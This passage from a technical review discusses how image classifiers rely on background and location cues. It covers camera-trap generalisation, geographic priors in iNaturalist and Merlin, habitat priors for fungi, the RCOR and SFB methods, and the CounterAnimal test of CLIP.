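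Beery and colleagues do not report a direct test of this explanation, but camera traps allow a fairly clean one. Wind and rising heat often trigger the cameras when no animal is there. One could show these empty frames to a network trained only on pictures with animals and count how often it predicts the species most common at the camera that took the frame.

The indirect evidence is consistent with the explanation but does not rule out others. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so an overall shift in which species are common probably does not explain the errors. Cropping halved the gap in percentage points, as expected if much of it came from the background. But cropping also enlarges small animals, and a crop still includes some ground and the camera's lighting, which was infrared at some locations and a white flash at others.

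Some of the new-camera pictures may also be harder to classify. *WildIng* (2026) reports that CLIP, which had not trained on this collection, correctly classified 39.1% of the familiar-camera set and 34.7% of the new-camera set. CLIP could not have memorised the ten training cameras, so the difference must have another cause.

Later papers sometimes overstate the result. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) says that such a network learns to associate species with the backgrounds, vegetation and lighting of particular camera stations "rather than with the animals themselves". But the network in the experiment recognised about 80% of cropped animals at cameras it had never trained on, so it must have learned a good deal about the animals.

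### iWildCam and the results of 2025 and 2026

The experiment led to a series of competitions called iWildCam. *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* (2019) had no labels for individual species. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) added a region and species that are missing from the training images. Most researchers now use a version of the 2020 competition dataset adapted for *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift. This version has 203,029 images of 182 species from 323 cameras in several countries. The training images come from 243 of the cameras, and the other 80 are for validation and testing at new locations.

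Besides background, these cameras differ in illumination, camera angle, vegetation, colour and how often each animal appears (*DataS^3*, 2025). A low score at new iWildCam cameras therefore cannot be attributed to background shortcuts alone. General-purpose training has not solved the problem, since Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* that CLIP does poorly on iWildCam without further training on the task.

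Other collections show the same drop. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites a Parks Canada study in which accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at unseen ones. Newer systems do much better at new sites, at least when they specialise in one region. The same paper tested DeepFaune-UK, a classifier for British wildlife, on 20,212 images from outside its training data, and the classifier labelled 88.8% correctly. SpeciesNet, a global classifier with more than 2,000 labels, was correct on 59.0%.

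Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, found a similar pattern on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. DeepFaune-SSA, which covers 33 kinds of African animal, identified the species correctly in 90.1% of the images. It runs a general animal detector, then classifies a square crop around each animal, which removes most of the background. SpeciesNet scored 53.0%, mainly because it gave a species label for only 57% of the images and usually gave a broader label for the rest. Its species labels were usually correct.

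DeepFaune-SSA's validation images also came from cameras not used for training, but they belonged to the same collections as the training images. On those images its macro-F1 was 0.995. (F1 combines how many of a species' animals the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that species, and macro-F1 averages this over all species equally.) This score is not directly comparable with the 90.1% accuracy, because the measures differ and Fergus chose the version of the network with the best validation score. Even so, the drop suggests that a new camera in a familiar project is a much easier test than a new project.

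Images from a familiar camera can also change with the season. Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days because splitting the data at a single date made the test harder, as the vegetation and species changed. An ecologist who trains a classifier in spring has to use it in autumn, so the 19% error at familiar cameras is probably optimistic. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that tests across sites miss what ecologists need, and studies recognition at the same cameras over time.

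### Multiplying by a range map

The European toad and the spiny toad look alike but tend to live in different parts of Europe. A person who knows where a photograph comes from can often tell which toad it shows. Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, give a classifier the same information through a *geographic prior*, an estimate of which species to expect at a place and date before anyone looks at the picture. For an image I, a place and date x, and a species y, they use

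P(y | I, x) ∝ P(y | I) × P(y | x).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". One multiplies the two probabilities for each species, then rescales the products to sum to one. P(y | I) can come from any image classifier that outputs probabilities. P(y | x) comes from a separate model that never receives the image.

Suppose the classifier gives a blurred photograph a 60% probability of showing a spiny toad and a 40% probability of showing a European toad. At the photograph's location, the prior is 0.05 for the spiny toad and 0.95 for the European toad. Multiplying each probability by its prior gives 0.03 and 0.38, so the combined answer is "European toad", with a probability of 93%. For a sharp photograph from the same location that the classifier scores as 99% spiny, the combined answer would still be "spiny toad", with a probability of 84%.

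The formula follows from Bayes' rule and two assumptions. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | I, x) = P(I, x | y) × P(y) / P(I, x).

The first assumption is that the image and the location are independent once the species is known. This means that photographs of spiny toads look the same wherever people take them. P(I, x | y) then splits into P(I | y) × P(x | y), and applying Bayes' rule to each part gives

P(y | I, x) ∝ P(y | I) × P(y | x) / P(y).

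The second assumption is that every species is equally common overall, so P(y) is the same for all of them and drops out.

Mac Aodha and colleagues acknowledge that a photograph's background may contain information about its location, which breaks the first assumption. If a classifier has already favoured the spiny toad because of the dry scrub behind it, a prior that favours spiny toads in dry regions counts some of the same evidence twice, and the combined answer will be too confident. Multiplying the output of a network that had memorised its camera sites by a species list for each site would cause the same problem.

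The prior is a small neural network that takes longitude, latitude and the day of the year as inputs. It learns from sightings, which record where people found a species but not where they looked and failed to find it. Training pushes a species' score towards one where somebody has recorded it and towards zero elsewhere. This effectively treats an unrecorded species as absent, which Mac Aodha and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". They also modelled the habits of individual photographers during training, because a missing record is stronger evidence of absence when the photographer usually reports that kind of species. Leaving out the photographers' habits made almost no difference.

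| Test photographs | Image alone | With the prior |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2018, 8,142 species | 60.2% | 72.7% |
| iNaturalist 2017, 5,089 species | 63.3% | 69.6% |
| NABirds, simulated locations | 76.1% | 81.5% |
| BirdSnap, simulated locations | 70.1% | 79.6% |
| BirdSnap, real locations | 70.1% | 71.8% |
| Everyday objects from Flickr, location only | 50.2% | 50.7% |

The iNaturalist rows are for validation images. On the 2018 competition's test images, the gain was about 8 points instead of 12. Most of the gain came from location, since adding the date added less than one point on every dataset. The gain was almost zero for everyday objects, as expected for labels such as "ipod".

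For the simulated rows, the researchers gave each photograph the place and date of a sighting of the same species on eBird, Cornell's database of bird records. That location is unrelated to the photograph's background, so the independence assumption holds more or less by construction. This may be one reason the simulated gain on BirdSnap is so much larger than the real one. The real gain must also have been reduced because 40% of the real photographs had no location and the rest came from all over the world. The iNaturalist results are better evidence because both the photographs and their locations are real.

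The prior still helped when the image classifier was stronger. For a classifier with larger input images and longer training, adding the prior raised accuracy on the 2018 validation set from 66.2% to 77.5%.

### What iNaturalist and Merlin do

In 2023, iNaturalist introduced the Geomodel, a location model developed with Mac Aodha, Cole, Perona and others. It is trained on iNaturalist observations and a map of elevation, and covered about 80,000 species at launch. The website scales its image model's score for each species according to how likely that species is at the location. On average, the first suggestion was right 75% of the time from the image alone and 87% with the Geomodel. iNaturalist (2026) updated both models in May 2026.

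The website also uses the Geomodel to filter suggestions. It labels a species "Expected Nearby" if the location falls within the boundary of that species' predicted range. According to iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?*, the site shows only suggestions with this label by default, unless no similar-looking species is expected nearby. The launch version took a location but no date, and one user complained that it therefore listed migratory birds as expected in seasons when they would be extremely rare.

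Merlin's step-by-step identification starts with the date and location, which the Cornell Lab of Ornithology calls its "first and most important questions". Merlin draws on more than 800 million eBird sightings. For photographs, the Lab also asks users to enter where and when they took the picture, which helps the app focus on the species they most likely encountered. If the answer looks wrong, an eBird help page suggests tapping "I Don't Know" on the location and date screen, so that Merlin identifies the bird without using either.

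### Mushrooms, what they grow on and when

*Danish Fungi 2020* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2021) tests whether more specific information about surroundings also helps. Its dataset has 295,938 images of 1,604 species from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, to which thousands of volunteers contribute. For nearly every image, the volunteer had chosen one of 32 habitats, such as mixed woodland, and one of 32 substrates, the materials that fungi grow on. A substrate can rule out a whole genus, since *Trametes* grows only on wood and *Russula* on soil.

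For a species S, an image I and a piece of information D, such as the habitat, they use

P(S | I, D) ∝ P(S | I) × P(S | D) / P(S).

P(S | D) is the share of training images with that habitat that show the species. This version keeps the division by P(S) because some species in the atlas are far more common than others. Suppose one mushroom has ten times as many training images as another, both in beech woods and everywhere else. A beech wood then doesn't favour either species, but P(S | D) is still ten times as high for the common one. The image classifier was trained on the same uneven collection and already favours the common species, so without the division the formula would count its frequency twice.

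*FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on a harder set of six genera with many similar species. The table gives the accuracy gain, in percentage points, from each kind of information.

| Information added | Danish Fungi 2020, larger vision transformer | Danish Fungi 2020, smaller vision transformer | FungiTastic, EfficientNet-B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.3 |
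| Substrate | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.2 |
| Month | 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.9 |
| All three | 2.95 | 3.81 | 3.6 |

The larger transformer reached 80.5% from images alone, so a gain of 2.95 points removed about 15% of its errors. The smaller one started from 73.5% and gained more, as usually happens when the object cue is weaker. In all three columns, the combined gain is a little below the sum of the separate gains, probably because the three overlap. For instance, a habitat such as woodland makes some substrates much more likely.

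Danish Fungi 2020 split its images at random, so its test could not show whether the links between fungi and their surroundings hold over time. FungiTastic trained on observations up to the end of 2021 and tested on those from 2023. Habitat, substrate and month still helped, so their usefulness is at least not limited to one batch of data. However, most of the observations come from Denmark, and a table of Danish habitats might mislead a classifier in Spain.

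The labels are also somewhat circular. When a volunteer proposes a species, the atlas calculates a reliability score that depends partly on where and in what season the species occurs. Other users and experts can then raise the score or overrule the name. A record that fits the usual month is therefore easier to approve, and a classifier that uses the month may get credit for agreeing with the atlas's own rule. A commenter on iNaturalist's announcement has a similar worry about three Californian tree frogs. The commenter doubts that anyone can tell them apart by appearance, yet nearly all the identifications match the range map. FungiTastic includes 2,041 observations with names based on DNA, which would avoid this problem, but the gains in the table come from its ordinary test set.

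The fungi formula also assumes that a species looks the same whatever its habitat, substrate and month. Picek and colleagues admit that this is often false, because the substrate shows in the picture. Janouskova and colleagues use a method that recognises the object and the scene separately. They also test it on fungi, but take the context from the photograph.

### Keeping the location outside the network

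The 16-to-1 preference for raccoons beside the boulder is also a location prior. It contains the same kind of information as P(y | x) and is just as useful at the camera by the stream. But the camera-trap network stores this prior among millions of parameters, mixed with what it has learned about raccoons, while iNaturalist stores its location prior in a separate model.

A separate model of where species occur is easier to check than a network that has memorised its backgrounds, because people can look up its mistakes. iNaturalist, for example, publishes a map of where it expects each species. In *Geomodel Hexagons Still Lacking Basic Error Checking*, a user shows that the map omits a shrub, *Malacothamnus fremontii*, from part of Sequoia National Park where people have recorded it several times. The website was suggesting a related species that nobody had recorded in the park.

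A separate location model is also easier to replace. Before the Geomodel, iNaturalist counted sightings in one-degree grid squares and weighted the image scores by these counts, which gave 83% accuracy. Switching to the Geomodel raised accuracy to 87% with the same image scores. Changing what a camera-trap network has learned about a site would require retraining the network.

Finally, the separate prior can be left out. When a photograph has no location, Mac Aodha and colleagues give every species the same prior, so the prediction depends only on the image. Merlin's "I Don't Know" button has much the same effect. The camera-trap network has no such setting, and it may still favor raccoons in any photograph with a similar boulder.

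None of this removes shortcuts from the image classifier itself. In *AI matching to background color instead of organism*, an iNaturalist user describes a photograph of a mite on a white background. The website suggested mostly aquatic invertebrates, which people often photograph against white. Others report that it suggests the dogbane leaf beetle for pictures of dogbane, a plant. These are anecdotes, but they resemble the case of the empty hummingbird feeders. A location prior would not help much with the beetle error, because the beetle presumably lives where dogbane grows.

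### A species outside its range

Suppose the toad in the sharp photograph is a spiny toad, in a region where nobody has recorded one. The classifier is 99% confident, but the prior for the spiny toad is now 0.001 and the prior for the European toad is 0.999. The combined probability of "spiny toad" is 9%. If the prior were zero, no photograph could change the answer. A hard filter has the same effect, and SpeciesNet filters its predictions by country.

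iNaturalist measured how often its own filter removes the right answer. The correct species was missing from the "Expected Nearby" suggestions in about 6 of every 100 observations. Many of these may be ordinary gaps in the Geomodel, like the shrub in Sequoia, and not new arrivals. Someone who looks only at the default list will still miss the right name.

Average accuracy barely reflects this drawback. If one photograph in a thousand showed a species outside its range, a system that misidentified all of them would lose only 0.1 points, compared with the 12 points that iNaturalist gained. Yet those photographs may be the first sign of an invasion or of a species moving north. iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations* gives the example of the Joro spider, an Asian species that is spreading across the southeastern United States and has turned up in Boston. The Geomodel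 can also be slow to reflect established populations. In 2024, it still flagged Italian cave salamanders in Germany as unexpected, after more than 60 observations there.

But most out-of-range records are wrong, so some suspicion is reasonable. iNaturalist ranked 2.1 million dragonfly observations by how unusual their locations were and sent the top 223 to an expert, who found 197 (88%) misidentified. The other 26 included a genuine range extension in Colorado. In a similar trial with hoverflies, 73% of the 365 most unusual observations were misidentified. A prior that suppressed all of these records would have removed many errors and a few discoveries.

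In October 2024, iNaturalist added a search for unusual records, which uses the prior to direct reviewers to the records it would otherwise count against. But the search can find a spiny toad only if somebody has already identified it as one. If the website suggests "European toad" and the observer accepts, the record looks ordinary and the search misses it. Because the Geomodel trains on iNaturalist's observations, such a mistake could even strengthen its prediction that only European toads live there.

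Comparing the image-only answer with the combined one before anyone accepts a name would catch some of these cases. For the sharp photograph, the image alone gives "spiny toad" at 99%, while the combined formula gives "European toad" at 91%. A program that computes both could show them side by side or send the photograph to an expert. It can do this only because the prior is separate, since a network whose parameters already encode location gives a single answer.

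## Recognising the object and the scene separately, then combining them

iNaturalist can keep location out of its image classifier because the observer supplies the location separately. For most photographs, the only record of the surroundings is the picture itself, and a classifier receives object and scene together. Janouskova and colleagues separate them by cropping. Their method, RCOR (Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition), makes one prediction from the object and another from the whole photograph, then chooses between the two.

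### The objection to the word "spurious"

Janouskova and colleagues complain that researchers commonly dismiss frequent pairings of object and background as spurious correlations, and so ignore what context contributes. In one of their examples, a spectacled bear's facial markings are partly hidden, but the vegetation around it is a useful clue because spectacled bears eat mostly plants. They also show that context can mislead, using the example of a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow wrongly suggests a snow leopard.

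Taesiri and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the objects and the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs. The background classifier was right for nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong. Some of that accuracy may come from traces of the removed object, such as its size, but the result still suggests that backgrounds contain useful information.

Their practical objection to suppressing the background during training is that a network that learns to concentrate on the object never learns the cues it would need when the object is unclear. Replacing the backgrounds also requires deciding which new ones to use and how often, and nobody knows the best mixture. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* assumes that the foreground determines the label. This is compatible with the bear example, because the bear's body does determine its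 species, even though a photograph may not show enough of the body to identify it.

### How RCOR picks an answer

RCOR works in three steps:

1. A detector, OWLv2, draws boxes around anything that looks like an object. It gives each box k an *objectness* score, w_k, without knowing what the object is. RCOR keeps the box with the highest score, w₁, and any other box that scores above 0.2.
2. A classifier labels the crop inside each box and, separately, the whole photograph. Its confidence is p_k for crop k and p_F for the whole photograph.
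3. RCOR picks the crop with the largest w_k × p_k. It gives that crop's label if

w_k × p_k > w₁ × p_F,

and otherwise the label for the whole photograph.

In an example with invented numbers, a photograph shows a cow on a beach beside an umbrella. The detector gives the cow an objectness of 0.60 and the umbrella 0.40. The classifier labels the cow's crop "cow" with 70% confidence, the umbrella's crop "umbrella" with 95%, and the whole photograph "seashore" with 65%. The cow scores 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 and the umbrella 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38, so RCOR picks the cow's crop. The whole photograph scores 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39, so the answer is "cow". Without the objectness weights, the answer would be "umbrella".

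When the chosen crop also has the highest objectness score, the weights cancel and RCOR takes the more confident prediction. Janouskova and colleagues illustrate this with two photographs and the vision-language model CLIP. CLIP labelled a crop of a car "plug" with 46% confidence and the whole photograph "car" with 80%, so RCOR takes "car". For an apple, CLIP labelled the crop "apple" with 99% confidence and the whole photograph "tennis ball" with 89%, so RCOR takes "apple". The researchers chose which incorrect labels to offer CLIP, so the examples illustrate the rule without testing it.

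RCOR never makes a prediction from the background alone, because the whole photograph it uses includes the object. Janouskova and colleagues also tried masking out the object to get such a prediction, but found notable gains only on Spawrious, the set of artificial dog photographs described earlier.

### Accuracy with and without the surroundings

The main tests used ConvNeXt V2-Tiny, a fairly small network. For some datasets, the researchers fine-tuned the crop classifier, training it further on cropped objects. ImageNet-A contains photographs that its makers chose because classifiers got them wrong, and ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and places. The FungiTastic figures average accuracy over mushroom species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

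| Test photographs | Fine-tuned on crops? | Whole photograph | Crop | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no | 82.35% | 82.23% | 83.38% |
| ImageNet-A | no | 10.36% | 29.99% | 25.64% |
| ObjectNet | no | 25.70% | 39.25% | 37.86% |
| Hard ImageNet | no | 81.33% | 76.40% | 81.33% |
| Stanford Dogs | yes | 72.42% | 77.51% | 78.19% |
| FungiTastic | yes | 47.57% | 44.96% | 48.17% |
| Spawrious | yes | 37.91% | 94.31% | 82.95% |

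The combination was never worse than the whole photograph in these tests, and on ImageNet, Stanford Dogs and FungiTastic it beat both the photograph and the crop. Where the crop was far better than the whole photograph, the combination kept most of the gain.

The crop column gives the results of discarding the background. The combination scored 1.15 points higher than the crop on ImageNet and 4.35 points lower on ImageNet-A. On a mixture of the two kinds of photograph, the combination would therefore do better if fewer than about 21% were like those in ImageNet-A. This is only a rough guide, since ImageNet-A photographs are hard for many reasons besides their backgrounds.

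Cropping also enlarges the object, which can help regardless of the background. On ObjectNet, cropping each photograph to its centre, without a detector, raised accuracy from 25.70% to 37.53%, nearly as high as RCOR's crop did. On ImageNet-A, the centre crop reached only 13.77% accuracy, so finding the object mattered much more there.

The fungi results are weaker evidence for context than they look. Janouskova and colleagues suggest that the crops did worse because they left out the habitat and neighbouring mushrooms, but also admit that the boxes were crude. An earlier version of the work, *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024), used a larger network and found almost no difference between crops (43.09%) and whole photographs (43.17%). Adding the recorded habitat raised accuracy on crops by 4.2 points, which is better evidence that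 surroundings help with fungi.

The large vision-language model SigLIP2 depended more on context for ordinary photographs. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.12% on whole photographs to 77.15% on crops, then rose to 82.41% with the combination. On Spawrious, it scored 95.33% on whole photographs and 96.43% with the combination. SigLIP2 had not been trained on Spawrious, so it could not have learned that dataset's false link between breed and scenery.

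### Why the combination loses to the crop on Spawrious

On Spawrious, RCOR's combination was 11 percentage points less accurate than the crop classifier alone. The accuracies of the crop classifier, the whole-photograph network and their combination imply that the combination was right for between 73% and 82% of the photographs that only the crop classifier got right. For the rest, the whole-photograph network was wrong but more confident than the crop classifier.

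That confidence comes from the training data. In the ConvNeXt experiments of the earlier paper, each breed was paired with the same scenery in every training photograph, without the exceptions that Lynch and colleagues included. The whole-photograph network was right for 99.9% of the validation photographs, which kept the same pairings, and for 43.2% of the test photographs. Its high confidence was justified on the validation photographs, so checking it there would have revealed no problem.

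*Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) helps to explain the result. They combined a standard network with one designed to be robust, and the pair did well on both familiar and shifted data across eleven datasets with natural shifts. Their analysis requires both networks to be calibrated on familiar data, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It also requires the new data to contain no spurious features whose link to the label has reversed. Spawrious is designed to break this second condition by swapping the breeds' scenery. The analysis covers a different way of combining networks, but the same difficulty applies to any rule that relies on confidence.

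The earlier paper tested a more cautious rule, which accepts the crop's answer whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise takes the more confident of the two answers. This rule scored 91.26% on Spawrious, almost the same as the crop alone (91.31%), while always taking the more confident answer scored 76.66%. On FungiTastic, however, the cautious rule scored only 44.73%, compared with 48.27% for a rule that learned how much weight to give each input for each species.

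Choosing among such rules requires some idea of where the classifier will be used. When the researchers chose a rule by its accuracy on the validation photographs, it scored about 43% on Spawrious, no better than using the whole photograph. The scenery was never misleading in the validation photographs, so they gave no reason to favour the crop.

Tests with a ResNet-50 allow a comparison with methods that change the training. These used the easiest version of Spawrious, with 3% and 13% exceptions in its two training sets:

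| Method | Accuracy on Spawrious |
|---|---|
| IRM | 75.45% |
| Standard training (Lynch and colleagues) | 77.49% |
| Group DRO | 80.58% |
| Whole photograph (Janouskova and colleagues) | 80.90% |
| CORAL | 89.66% |
| Just Train Twice | 90.24% |
| RCOR, combination | 91.91% |
| RCOR, crop only | 96.38% |

Cropping works so well here partly because the images in Spawrious are generated close-ups of dogs, which a detector prompted with "dog" will rarely miss.

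Lynch and colleagues also built a harder kind of test. In the training photographs, two breeds share two kinds of scenery, and the other two breeds share two different kinds. The test photographs swap the scenery between the pairs. On the hardest version, the best of their six training methods scored 68.93%, although all six scored 98 to 99% when the scenery matched the training data. Cropping would presumably help here too, since the dogs themselves don't change.

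### Why Hard ImageNet goes wrong

RCOR's detector is built to detect anything object-like. The objects in Hard ImageNet are small and appear beside more conspicuous ones, so the detector may well box the skier and miss the skis. When the crop classifier was not fine-tuned, the combination was only as accurate as using the whole photograph. Fine-tuning the crop classifier lowered the combination's accuracy to 79.20%, about two points below that of the whole photograph.

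To test how much the boxes mattered, Janouskova and colleagues gave the detector the correct label and let it search for that object. The fine-tuned crop classifier then rose from 72.27% to 80.93%, and the combination from 79.20% to 85.47%. The researchers conclude that finding the object is the limiting factor. The higher figures are an upper limit, because a detector in use would not know the label.

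In their own results, better boxes without fine-tuning lowered the crop classifier's accuracy from 76.40% to 66.27%. A likely reason is that the inaccurate boxes had included helpful context, such as the rest of the keyboard around a space bar. A classifier trained only on space bars in keyboards can fail to recognise one when the crop shows just a plain strip of plastic. RCOR therefore needs both an accurate box and a classifier that can recognise the object without its usual surroundings.

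### How much of the gain comes from having two predictions

Two networks rarely make all the same mistakes, so combining them, which is called ensembling, often raises accuracy even when both receive the same picture. RCOR picks one answer rather than averaging, but it can still benefit from ensembling, and Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of their improvement.

The earlier paper includes a control in which the researchers combined two networks that both received whole photographs. They used validation data to choose how to combine them, so the method was not exactly RCOR's rule.

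| Dataset | One network, whole photograph | Two networks, whole photograph | Crop and whole photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| FungiTastic | 43.17% | 48.54% | 48.27% |
| Stanford Dogs | 90.28% | 91.13% | 92.16% |
| Hard ImageNet labels, unusual backgrounds | 81.33% | 82.89% | 88.76% |

On FungiTastic, adding a second copy of the ordinary network helped slightly more than adding the crop, so ensembling could explain the whole gain. On Stanford Dogs, ensembling could explain a little under half of the gain. It explains much less of the gain on the last set, which has 226 pictures such as a volleyball on snow, but the detector received the correct labels on that set.

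The ImageNet test lacks this control, but two other results help interpret its gain of about one point. Using only the centre of each photograph, as is common in testing, gave 82.89%, so the gain over this usual baseline is only about half as large. Without the objectness weights, the combination scored 82.35%, the same as the whole photograph. Adding predictions was therefore not enough, and the weights seem to help by preventing confident predictions about the wrong object from determining the result. With EVA-02, a much larger network, the combination lowered ImageNet accuracy from 90.05% to 89.29%.

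The earlier paper reports that choosing the more confident of two answers, one from the crop and one from the whole photograph, raised BioCLIP's accuracy on FungiTastic from 18.62% to 37.80%. The 37.80% is almost certainly a mistake. The crops alone scored 16.87%, and the combined method can be right only when at least one of the two answers is, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 16.87 + 18.62 = 35.49%. The later paper reports 18.79% for BioCLIP with RCOR.

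### Relearning what the background means

RCOR does not adjust the whole-photograph classifier, even where the relation between scenery and label has changed. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, propose relearning that relation in each new setting. They call a feature stable if its relation to the label is the same everywhere and unstable if the relation varies. Methods such as IRM try to discard unstable features, but their method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), keeps them and relearns how to use them without any labels from the new setting.

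SFB trains on labelled examples from several settings to learn a stable predictor and a separate set of unstable features. In the new setting, the stable predictor labels the examples. These *pseudo-labels* contain errors but are good enough to show how the unstable features now relate to the label.

Suppose the labels are "cow" and "camel", and pseudo-labels based on the animal's outline are right for 80% of each. In the new setting, 74% of the animals on sand get the pseudo-label "cow". SFB corrects this figure for the errors:

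P(cow | sand) = (0.74 + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1),

where ε₀ is the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on camels and ε₁ their accuracy on cows. Both are 0.8, so the result is 0.54 / 0.60 = 90%. Sand has become evidence for cows, perhaps because the photographs come from a beach. SFB can estimate ε₀ and ε₁ from the stable predictor's own confidence, provided that the predictor is calibrated.

SFB then combines the two cues by multiplying their odds:

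odds(cow | outline, ground) = odds(cow | outline) × odds(cow | ground) / odds(cow).

If cows and camels are equally common, the last term is 1. If the outline of an animal on sand gives a 20% chance of a cow, the combined odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, so the probability of a cow rises to 69%. The division has the same purpose as in the formula for fungi.

In the test on coloured digits, colour matches the label only 10% of the time. It is still as informative as a cue that is right 90% of the time, if the classifier reverses it. Standard training scored 27.9%, IRM 69.7% and SFB 88.1%. A network trained on labelled data from the test setting reached 89.9%.

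The gains on real images were smaller. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adapting to the new style raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points. On Camelyon17, a set of medical images, all the methods did about equally well when properly tuned. PACS changes the style of the whole picture, so it barely tests whether a model can relearn what a habitat indicates.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that SFB approaches the best possible classifier as the number of unlabelled examples grows, but the proof assumes that the stable and unstable features are independent once the label is known. SFB still reached 88.6% accuracy on artificial data that broke this assumption. A crop classifier might serve as the stable predictor for photographs, but a rectangular crop includes some background. If sand in the corners of the crop made the classifier predict "camel" too often, SFB would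 learn from those errors to associate sand with camels.

### Labels and knowledge of the setting

The methods differ in what somebody must supply before they can work:

| Method | Labels or annotations | Knowledge of where the classifier will work |
|---|---|---|
| Crop only | none beyond ordinary training; fine-tuning also needs training boxes, which a detector can draw | whether the background will be unhelpful or misleading |
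| RCOR | as for crop only | none to run it, but confidence can mislead if the old links reverse |
| AutoBackSwap | class labels and some roughly marked objects | a decision that the background should not count |
| SpuFix | no new labels, but people must identify the harmful cues | a decision about which cues are harmful |
| SFB | labelled examples from several training settings | unlabelled examples from the new setting |
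| ACTIR | labelled examples from several training settings | labelled examples from the new setting |

Neuhaus and colleagues' method, SpuFix, subtracts a feeder's contribution from the score for "hummingbird". ACTIR, by Jiang and Veitch, adapts unstable features much as SFB does, but needs labels to do so. Eastwood and colleagues also mention a method by Sun and colleagues that requires labels for the unstable feature itself, such as the type of scenery in each training photograph. These labels are rarely available.

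RCOR can require slightly more in practice. For FungiTastic, the researchers used labelled validation photographs to choose a weight of 1 for the whole photograph instead of w₁. Objectness scores are usually below 1, so this favours the context. In the example of the cow on the beach, the same change would raise the whole photograph's score from 0.39 to 0.65 and change the answer to "seashore".

SFB also needs a batch of photographs in which the background predicts the object in the same way throughout. A nature reserve with dozens of new cameras could supply thousands of unlabelled pictures, perhaps enough to learn which animals visit its streams and which keep to its ridges. A phone app that receives one photograph from a beach and the next from a zoo has no such batch. RCOR doesn't need one, because it can process each photograph on its own.

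## Animals in unusual places: background cues in vision-language models

Every repair described so far starts from a network trained on a limited set of photographs. A much larger collection might make repairs unnecessary, since it would include cows on beaches and polar bears in zoos. CLIP, the vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images, while the standard ImageNet collection has a little over a million. CLIP is more robust than ImageNet networks on many tests of distribution shift, but researchers designed most of those tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a test designed around CLIP's weaknesses.

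### How CounterAnimal chose its backgrounds

The CounterAnimal test set consists of real photographs from iNaturalist. For each kind of animal, the researchers downloaded the latest 300 to 800 pictures and removed those with wrong labels or with animals that were small or mostly hidden. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand with broad terms such as "snow", "grass" and "sky". A version of CLIP classified every photograph, choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 labels. For each animal, the photographs with the background on which CLIP was most accurate became the easy group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate became the hard group. The researchers kept only the animals for which the two accuracies differed by more than 5 points. That left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

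| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | snow | 97.6% | grass | 70.9% |
| Vulture | sky | 87.8% | tree | 41.8% |
| Bittern | grass | 80.5% | tree | 39.6% |
| Arctic fox | snow | 67.5% | grass | 26.1% |
| Dung beetle | earth | 56.9% | human hand | 17.0% |

Wang and colleagues describe the easy backgrounds as common and the hard ones as less common, although they chose them by CLIP's accuracy, not by frequency. To check this, they searched LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images, and counted backgrounds among the 100 closest matches for each animal. The easy background was more frequent for 36 of the 44 animals in their count. Polar bears, for example, appeared on snow 17 times and on grass once. Many of the counts are tiny, but rarity seems to partly explain why CLIP is less accurate on the hard backgrounds.

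It can't be the explanation for Arctic foxes, which appeared on snow 23 times and on grass 26 times. A more likely reason is that Arctic foxes are white in winter and brown in summer. A fox on grass is usually brown, so the animal's color changes along with the background.

### Letting an ImageNet network choose

On CounterAnimal, networks trained on ImageNet generally lost less accuracy from the easy group to the hard group than CLIP models of similar design. This comparison is biased against CLIP, because CLIP's mistakes determined the groups.

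Chance alone would produce some of the gap. Suppose a network correctly classifies 70% of an animal's photographs whatever the background, and we test it on 100 photographs from each of five backgrounds. Its accuracy on the best background will still be nearly 11 points higher than on the worst, on average. A second network will show a smaller gap between those same two sets of photographs, to the extent that it gets different photographs wrong.

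The results show signs of this. The CLIP model that chose the groups lost 30.2 points, while a model of the same design trained on OpenAI's data lost 23.5. The first model's loss also fell to 23.5 points when the researchers replaced their single text prompt with an average over 80 prompts. Another CLIP model, trained on the same data as the one that chose the groups, recognised beavers 9 points better on the background meant to be harder.

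Wang and colleagues also reversed the selection, using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the groups. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under each selection. Its CLIP models were trained on OpenAI's data, and B and L stand for the base and large sizes of vision transformer.

| Network | Training | Loss when CLIP chose the groups | Loss when the ImageNet network chose |
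|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 16.5 | 17.1 |
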